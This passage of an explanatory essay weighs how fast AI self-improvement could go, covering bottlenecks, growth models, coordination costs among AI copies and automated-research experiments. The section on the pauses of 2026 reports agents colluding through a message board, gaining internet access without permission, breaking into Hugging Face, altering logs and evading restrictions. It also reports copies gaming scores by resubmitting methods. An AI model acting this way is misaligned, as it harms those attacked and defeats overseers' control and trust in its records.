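- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei gives nuclear power as a technology that works but has been held back by regulation or misplaced fear.
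- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as how many transistors fit on a square centimetre of chip before they become unreliable.

To see how the first limit works, suppose a biologist runs ten experiments in sequence, each with five weeks of planning and analysis and three weeks of waiting for cells to grow. The project takes 80 weeks. If an AI did the planning and analysis instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks, 2.7 times the biologist's pace. If the AI also chose its experiments well enough to need only four, the project would take 12 weeks, nearly seven times the biologist's pace.

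Amodei expects AI to find many ways around physical and social limits over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or design treatments that can be tested in smaller trials. He thinks about one discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing.

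During those 25 years, DNA sequencing became much cheaper, which helped biologists work out what the bacterial system did, so the delay doesn't show that thinking alone would have been enough. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) separates these effects in a model where the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

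Amodei discussed recursive self-improvement only in a footnote. He thought AI would probably help build better AI, but the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He was concerned there with the speed of science outside AI, where he expected other factors to matter more. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that nobody can rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Amodei accepts that some ways exist, so they disagree about how many and how soon.

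Amodei's later essays take self-improvement more seriously. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. He would have less reason to ask for that if he expected outside limits alone to keep the pace manageable.

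### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws then change to make the most of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest.

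Safety is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They argue that complex models are harder to check before use, and give the example of a tool made by the health-records company Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

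Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. In many organisations, much of the relevant knowledge is tacit or private, so the same learning may have to be repeated in each one.

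People also use a new technology less than the number of users suggests. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey predates the widespread use of coding agents, so it is a poor guide to how much programmers use AI now.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced a large steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers. This took about 40 years.

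The comparison fits a hospital or a law firm better than an AI company. An AI company has few old buildings to replace, and its staff went from pasting chatbot answers into a text editor to supervising teams of agents in less than two years. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they are mostly concerned with AI's effects on the economy. Their reasons for expecting slow progress in the methods are more tentative. They point to AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, and to evidence from 241 academic subjects that new ideas break through less easily where researchers publish more papers.

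Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later warned readers against adopting their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan (2026) updated the view more substantially in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he accepted that a company could achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the laboratory. He now describes his framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks with the past. But he doesn't think self-improvement would automatically bring humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence, since each faces its own obstacles.

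*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to where each side expects progress to happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to depend on lessons from products in everyday use.

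### How long things take

The delays these arguments rely on range from almost nothing to decades, and some of the longest are in construction. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that new American power plants typically took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to starting operation.

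Datacentres can be much quicker to build. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built the first stage of its Colossus datacentre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory building in Memphis and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for enough power from the grid.

Laws vary even more, but one example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

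| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Putting better software to work in AI research | Almost none | Chan and colleagues |
| Experiment on cells | Days or weeks | Amodei |
| Training run for a leading model | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Unusually fast datacentre | 4 months | xAI |
| Experiment on animals | Months or more | Amodei |
| Chip factory, from announcement to production | 4½ years | TSMC |
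| Grid connection for a new US power plant, including construction | Nearly 5 years | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to high-risk duties | About 7 years | National Law Review, for the new dates |
| Clinical trials of a medical treatment | 10–15 years | Narayanan |
| Reorganising factories around electricity | 40 years | Narayanan |

These figures describe how people have done things so far, and few are physical minimums. Some of the time in a clinical trial is spent watching how patients respond, which no amount of intelligence can shorten much. Some is spent on paperwork, which Amodei thinks is often unnecessary. A company willing to pay can avoid a long queue, as the Colossus project did by buying its own turbines, but it is then limited by the supply of turbines.

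### Three loops that wait for different things

Copies of an AI could help to make better AI in three ways, and the delays affect each of them differently.

In the software loop, copies improve the software they run on, and the main waits are for experiments and training runs.

In the chip design loop, copies of the AI design chips that do more calculations per second or use less power. They can do much of the design work on computers, but a factory then has to make the new chips, and engineers have to test them and install them in large numbers. Existing factories can often make a new design, but the copies still can't run on it until the factory has made the chips.

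In the chip production loop, AI copies help build more factories, power plants and datacentres, or earn the money that pays for them. This is the slowest loop, because it depends on construction workers, permits and specialised suppliers. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A shortage at any of these suppliers can leave other equipment idle.

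Power could become another limit as datacentres grow. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest datacentre operating in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even if a company could make ten times as many chips next year, it would need enough electricity to run them.

### How the loops add up

Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for combining feedback loops. For each step in a loop, they take the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. They multiply these percentages to get the loop's strength. Progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

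Suppose software improves by 1%. Researchers then have better methods to build on, but new ideas are harder to find, and on net the flow of improvements rises by 0.4%. A larger workforce of copies adds another 0.5%. The total increase of 0.9% is less than the 1% needed to keep software growing at the same rate, so each doubling of software takes about 7% longer than the last.

Now suppose the better software also raises the company's revenue by 0.4%, the company spends all of the increase on chips, and a 1% increase in chips raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%. The money loop then has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined strength is 1.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last.

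That works only if the company can rent the extra chips at once. If everyone wants more chips and new factories take years, the money mostly raises the price of existing chips. The total then stays near 0.9 and progress slows until new supply arrives.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. Its model includes research in software, chips and other fields, as well as the production of ordinary goods. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher output can pay for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

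Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the results depend on only three things: the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in technology research, and the share of tasks that AI performs. If AI took over 13% of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would double. The last five percentage points matter so much because each feedback loop strengthens the others.

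Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that point as automating one in the production of final goods. Chip research has historically suffered less from diminishing returns than other fields, so extra effort there yields more. This complicates the physical view, because the chip research loop may be among the most powerful once it is running, even though it is one of the slowest to start.

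In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. But that calculation leaves out bottlenecks, and the model also assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, much as the formula for research compute does when σ is 1. If human tasks are harder to replace, each extra AI worker adds less than the last, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, although they show that AI could overcome them if it kept taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that in an economy just past the 13% threshold, growth would already be explosive, but output might take many decades to reach infinity.

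Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the same feedback loop with more of the delays included. In the simulation, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which determines what tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Those workers raise output, and the economy can invest part of the increase in more chips.

*GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make building more expensive the faster it is done. A company that tries to double its datacentres in one year has to outbid others for builders and equipment, so each dollar buys less than it would over five years. Users can also include an input in fixed supply, such as land, and the simulation allows for limits on energy. Rapid progress in AI therefore doesn't immediately lead to new chips, even when the profits would justify making them.

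The simulation in *GATE* assumes a single planner who invests in whatever benefits consumers most over time. Real companies compete, misjudge demand and don't capture all the benefits of their research. The simulation can allow for some of this by making investors uncertain or short-sighted, but it leaves out shortages of training data and the new kinds of work that might appear as AI takes over old ones. It is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting dates.

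### Whether money can keep buying chips

In recent years, investment has roughly tripled the world's stock of AI computing power each year. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 after their first-quarter results, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. If the total kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $12.6 trillion in 2031, or about 40% of current annual US output. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long unless AI makes the economy much larger, which the money loop would have to achieve.

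AI companies do not yet earn enough to pay for the boom. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August, and Axios put it near $70 billion in late September. Even with the higher OpenAI figure, the two companies' combined revenue is less than a fifth of the four technology companies' planned spending, and AI companies have many other costs. Most of the money comes from investors and from profits on other businesses, so the chip supply depends heavily on expectations about AI. The loop could weaken quickly if those expectations changed.

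### What better software can do without new chips

The main reply to the physical view is that these delays don't prevent copies from improving software on existing chips. A new chip factory takes more than four years, while Davidson and Houlden's central forecast is for three years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. If they are right, the software gains could start and end before any factory planned by the new AI opens.

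Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be easier to automate than most work because it takes place mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unusually good data on their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor find these conditions missing in hospitals and on public roads.

Narayanan's 2026 talk supports part of this reply. He thinks near-term self-improvement could make AI much faster and more efficient, because a computer can easily check whether a program has become faster. Greater efficiency would let a company run more copies on the same chips, which is the central step in the runaway argument. He doubts that self-improvement would bring creativity, which nobody knows how to test reliably.

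Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between narrow and broad abilities. Copies might become extremely good at the kinds of optimisation that AI research rewards without becoming much better at running a hospital or designing a drug. Progress would then accelerate on the measures that AI companies use, while the rest of the economy changed much less.

The reply also has a weakness, because software has so far improved while computing capacity was growing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could slow that growth. If software progress depends on access to more chips, construction delays would eventually slow it too.

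Where outside delays hold, they won't slow every effect of AI equally. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates faster improvement in models from wider effects that depend on adoption, and suggests that better AI will probably remove fewer barriers to adoption than people often assume. New dangers could therefore arrive quickly even if slow factories and trials delay the remedies.

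### Where the delays go when coding gets faster

Software companies are an early test of what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the work before AI. Even if they took no time, engineers would finish projects only about 1.5 times as fast.

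The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's rough division of the work gives a similar figure. If a third of a project went 2.8 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole project would go about 27% faster. The close match may be luck, since 180% is the top of a range and more activity doesn't always mean the same work takes less time. But the match is also what we would expect if code were being written faster than people could plan, check and release it.

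The missing downloads point to a further delay, because users have limited time to try new software. An AI company improving its own models doesn't face this problem in the same way, because it can use a better training method without persuading millions of customers, and a computer can run many of the tests. The company still has to decide which improvements to trust, and a mistake in a large training run costs much more than a bug in an app. If people have to approve each important change, thousands of extra copies of the AI may mostly add to the number of changes waiting for approval.

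Narayanan says the planning and delivery stages are arguably growing as coding shrinks. He also finds that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points on his team's measures. As long as reliability lags, companies have good reason to keep people checking the work. If it catches up, the benefits of faster coding could reach finished products fairly quickly.

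### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work although they had the chips to continue. The best-known cause was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

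OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups.

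OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses affected the software loop directly, whereas a shortage of factories or power plants would take some time to affect it. They were also much easier to reverse, because no physical limit required them. And one company's pause did not stop its competitors. When OpenAI had restricted work on Astra alone, most of the freed chips soon went to other models.

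Pausing would also set a company back further if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a company that stopped for two weeks would miss about as much progress as now takes 20 weeks, and a competitor that kept going could gain a large lead. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

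## Whether more copies bring proportionally more progress

Even with enough chips to run them, a thousand copies of an AI may do much less than a thousand times the research of one copy. Some research steps have to be done in order, some copies repeat what others have done, and all of them spend time keeping up with the rest. These losses make up the parallelization penalty. The feedback model behind the runaway view combines them into one number, λ, but they have different causes, and some are much easier to reduce than others.

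### Steps that have to follow one another

Suppose a research project would take one worker 40 weeks. Two of those weeks go to a chain of tests, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The other 38 weeks of work can be divided freely among workers. With 900 workers, the divisible part takes about seven hours, but the tests still take two weeks, so the project finishes only 19.6 times faster.

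The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a share s of the work is sequential and n workers divide the rest, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

In the example, s is 5%, so no number of workers can make the project more than 20 times faster. The first 20 workers make it 10 times faster, so adding another 880 can't double the pace.

Faster copies shorten sequential steps that involve thinking, but not those spent waiting for experiments. In Forethought's scenario of a 900-fold increase in labour, each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. If the 5% of the work that must be done in sequence is all thinking, it also goes 30 times as fast, and the whole project speeds up 367-fold. If that 5% is all waiting for experiments, the project again speeds up 19.6-fold.

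Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, contrasts it with Gustafson's law of 1988, which assumes that more workers take on a larger project in the same time. If the sequential part still takes 5% of the time, 900 workers can do about 855 times as much as one. An AI company could use extra copies to test more ideas each month instead of finishing one project sooner. It would need enough chips to run the tests, and the extra ideas would have to be worth testing.

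### Repeated work and the cost of keeping up

If 100 researchers each choose one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, without telling the others, they cover about 63 of the ideas on average. If 900 researchers do the same, they cover nearly all 100, but about eight-ninths of their work is repetition. Some repetition is useful for checking results, but few findings need to be checked eight times.

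The researchers could avoid this by talking to each other, but that takes time. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in 1975 that the effort a team spends on communication grows with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 900 people form more than 400,000.

Copies can post their results in one place instead of talking in pairs, but they still have to read what the others post. If each of 900 copies wrote a 500-token summary every day, reading them all would take each copy 450,000 tokens a day, compared with 5,000 in a team of ten.

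*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured coordination overhead in teams of AI agents building web applications. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, coordination offset more of the benefit of each added agent. The measurements cover tokens rather than the quality of the finished applications, and the best size for a research team might be different.

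### Trammell's missing ceiling

The standard growth models account for the parallelization penalty but put no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, whether it grows from ten to twenty or from one billion to two billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the lack of a limit is implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

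Better tools could let more researchers work usefully in parallel. An accurate simulation of the production line, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents among them. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work.

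This leads to three cases once AI does all the research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

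The earlier example, in which each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by 7%, gives a rough idea of how much poor coordination would slow progress. If parallelization technology is the scarcer input, only some of the new copies can do useful work. If the number that can work together grows 1.9-fold with each doubling of software, the pace rises by only 4%. At 1.78-fold the pace stays constant, and at 1.5-fold it falls by 10%. A fairly small shortfall in coordination is enough to stop the acceleration in this example because r is only 1.2.

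Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He also believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. But he argues that past growth rates can't show what will happen when the workforce grows much faster than it ever has. The outcome would then depend heavily on how fast parallelization technology improves, and he says researchers have barely studied that.

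More chips alone would not remove the ceiling, because each training run contains calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones. A company also could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, which is too many to store, let alone test.

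### Why copies may work together better than people

A new human researcher may need months to learn how a team's code works and what the team has already tried. A new AI copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, so it immediately knows everything in that copy's notes. Copies can also exchange code, experiment logs and other data in forms they can use directly. Trammell expects these advantages to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together when AI takes over from people. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, which could help progress considerably in some economic models.

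Copies share mistakes as well as knowledge, and Trammell calls their current lack of diversity a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

Suppose many copies estimate how well a new training method will work, and a company averages their answers. If the copies' errors are independent, the average of 900 answers is far more accurate than the average of five. But if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, a standard result in statistics shows that the average of 900 is only about as accurate as the average of five independent estimates, and adding more copies hardly improves it.

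Shared blind spots matter less when the copies can settle a question by experiment, which gives them new information, than when they're deciding which experiments to run. If 100 copies all favour the same ten of 100 promising ideas, they'll neglect the other 90 however well they share their results.

Trammell expects developers to reduce this problem eventually. Neural networks are easier to change than human brains, so further training could make a group of copies more varied than a human team of the same size. Developers could also combine different models, but early results are inconsistent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 mixed teams on a web research task. With a central coordinator, the mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored two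 points higher. Many of these teams combined a strong model with a weaker one, so the results provide little evidence about mixing equally capable models that think differently.

### When dividing the work helps

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. In the others, they worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The researchers tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, which gave 260 combinations. They held the total computing budget constant, so each agent in a larger team had less to work with.

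The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from using a team, from the worst kind to the best.

| Task | One agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

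In the finance task, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while others looked at news and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to read the sources one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, an agent making an object must find the recipe, then move the materials into place, then craft the object. Teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see, and they used much of their budget on messages about a task that one agent could finish in three steps.

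Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents. The study's best-supported pattern was that teams tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Adding agents also helped only up to a point. In a test with one to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven, while a stronger one gained little after five when the agents worked under a coordinator.

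The experiment is a good test of whether to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents. It is less informative about research teams, because the average budget was only 4,800 tokens per attempt. GPT-5 typically used at least 20 times as many on a software task that takes a person an hour. An agent with millions of tokens can read the other agents' reports and keep most of its budget for its own work. A company in the runaway scenario would also gain computing capacity as its software improved, so it could add copies without giving each one less computing.

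### Anthropic's automated researchers

In two experiments at Anthropic, parallel copies of an AI did research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to teach it. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 after five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. They shared their findings on a forum and could copy each other's code.

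Each copy began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight to give different training examples. The researchers also ran nine copies without suggestions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), those copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored nearly three times as high as the humans. Both groups had nine copies of the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the different suggestions. A few sentences of advice prevented much of the repetition, but people wrote them, and a company running a million copies would need some other way to produce enough different suggestions.

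The comparison with people is less clear. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the copies' time. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two kinds of task the copies had not worked on. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no clear improvement. They suspect that this was partly because of how they applied the method.

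In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small model, including lying under pressure and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced researchers also submitted ideas after working on them for up to eight hours. The copies' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

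The copies again chose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This time the lack of variety did not seem to slow their progress. Scores kept rising while the range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly, and giving the five copies different human-written ideas to start from did not help. The newer model may have needed less guidance, and the copies could see a ranking of every method so far and switch to whatever was working. Choosing similar methods probably does less harm when those methods are good, as they may have been here.

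Chen and colleagues also tested whether sharing results helped, by removing the forum where copies read each other's findings. Without the forum, the team working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with it. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

A team that tries more methods is also more likely to mistake a lucky score for a real improvement. The best result for each behaviour came from roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score contained some random error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and more attempts would increase that error. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, a copy had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers therefore checked the reported methods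 with other tests and on larger models, where most of the improvements held up.

These experiments suited parallel copies unusually well, since each attempt was short and produced a score. In 48 hours, a copy can make dozens of attempts one after another if each training run takes half an hour, but only one if each run takes two days. Chen and colleagues expect this limit to slow progress on problems that appear only after a model has worked for days.

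In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, helped train a stronger one by testing more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 over about 60 hours. The best set raised the early version's score on a safety test to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This resembles one step in a self-improvement loop, although it changed the stronger model's behavior, not its capabilities.

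### Building on a shared record

In both Anthropic experiments, copies could build on each other's work. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and several universities, describes a system designed around this. Each worker is a fresh copy of the model that looks through a shared store of code and results, decides for itself what would be useful, adds one piece of work and stops. Workers post what they are doing so that others can avoid repeating it, and record which earlier results they used.

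On 50 tasks that involved rebuilding a program without seeing its code, the average score was 73.1% with 100 workers and 79.4% with 500. A single agent that the researchers repeatedly told to continue never got above 65.1% with a comparable amount of computing.

The workers behind these figures ran only five at a time, so going from 100 workers to 500 meant about five times as much work in sequence, with the same number of copies working in parallel. The results show that a shared record helps later workers keep improving a program after a single agent has stopped making progress, but they don't test 500 copies working at once, when each would have far fewer finished results to build on.

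Even with five workers at a time, about one in six stopped without contributing because it found that another had done or was doing the same work. Stopping kept duplicates out of the shared store, but the computing already used was lost. Workers typically examined five to seven earlier versions of the program instead of reading everything, but reading still took more resources as the store grew.

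Making workers wait for one another also slowed the work. In a smaller test, starting workers in waves, with each wave finishing before the next began, took 49 minutes instead of 38 and produced about the same scores.

Shah and colleagues also gave the system open-ended problems in AI research. In one, 12 workers spent 72 hours redesigning a small language model. Four of the six changes in the final design came from separate lines of work. One had begun as a failed experiment, which another worker extended 49.5 hours later. The shared record made this possible, but the later worker could build on the experiment only after someone had run it.

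The researchers ran this project twice, once with eight chips for experiments and once with four. The original model had an error score of 3.147, where lower is better. The run with eight chips reduced it to 2.890, and the run with four reduced it to 2.894. With the same number of copies, half the chips produced 98% of the improvement, which is some evidence against the compute view. But each version ran only once, and the models were far smaller than the near-frontier models that the dispute over research compute is about.

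In another project, workers rejected a promising design after testing it on only 128 examples. Other workers tested it again on 512 and found it was better, and it became the winner. The workers were copies with the same weights, yet they corrected the mistake by collecting more data.

### Telling the gains apart

A team of agents can outperform one agent because it has more copies, uses more computing, or organises the work better. Most experiments change at least two of these at once. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to changing only one.

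| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one agent or a team | How agents divided the work | Total computing budget | From 70% worse to 81% better |
| Wen and colleagues, with or without starting suggestions | Variety of directions | Nine copies | Faster progress and a higher score with suggestions |
| Chen and colleagues, with or without a forum | Sharing of results | Five copies | 23.3% with, 17.1% without |
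| Shah and colleagues, 100 or 500 workers | Total work done | Five copies at a time | 73.1% and 79.4% |
| Shah and colleagues, eight or four chips | Computing for experiments | Twelve copies | 2.890 and 2.894 |

Better coordination clearly helped in some of these experiments, and more total work helped too, with diminishing returns. None of the comparisons measures the value of extra copies alone, which would require adding copies while keeping the working time, the computing available to each copy and the coordination method the same. Shah and colleagues caution that they haven't isolated how much of their system's performance comes from reusing earlier work.

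Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Shah and colleagues ran a similar project with a related model, NanoChat. Twenty workers completed 1,465 successful tests in 24 hours and reduced NanoChat's error score from 0.993 to 0.905. However, Shah and colleagues did not repeat the project with different numbers of workers under the same conditions.

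Such a test also has to separate the parallelization penalty from the slowdown that occurs as improvements get harder to find. A group of 100 agents might use up the easy ideas on the first day and then slow down, even if the agents coordinated perfectly. One way to separate the two is to measure how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. Suppose ten agents need 100 hours. If 100 agents need ten hours, there is no penalty. If they need 40 hours, ten times as many agents have made progress only 2.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, that would be too low for acceleration.

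Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the useful size of a team can grow, which the standard models leave out. Larger groups would also need more chips for experiments. Otherwise, 100 agents sharing eight chips might look badly coordinated when they were only waiting for a free chip.

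## What access to libraries, the internet and institutions adds

A new AI model has already learned from much of what people have put online. More access helps with what training missed, such as text its developer never had and events after the developer collected the training data. Institutions can also check results, and reading can't replace those checks.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how much public human-written text developers could use for training. After adjusting for quality and for how often a developer can usefully repeat the same text, the researchers put this stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032.

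Most leading developers keep the size of their training sets secret. Alibaba, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of many of its models, said it trained the Qwen3 models of April 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, or 12% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Other models had written some of that text, so the human-written part was less than 12% of that estimate. Newer models may have been trained on more.

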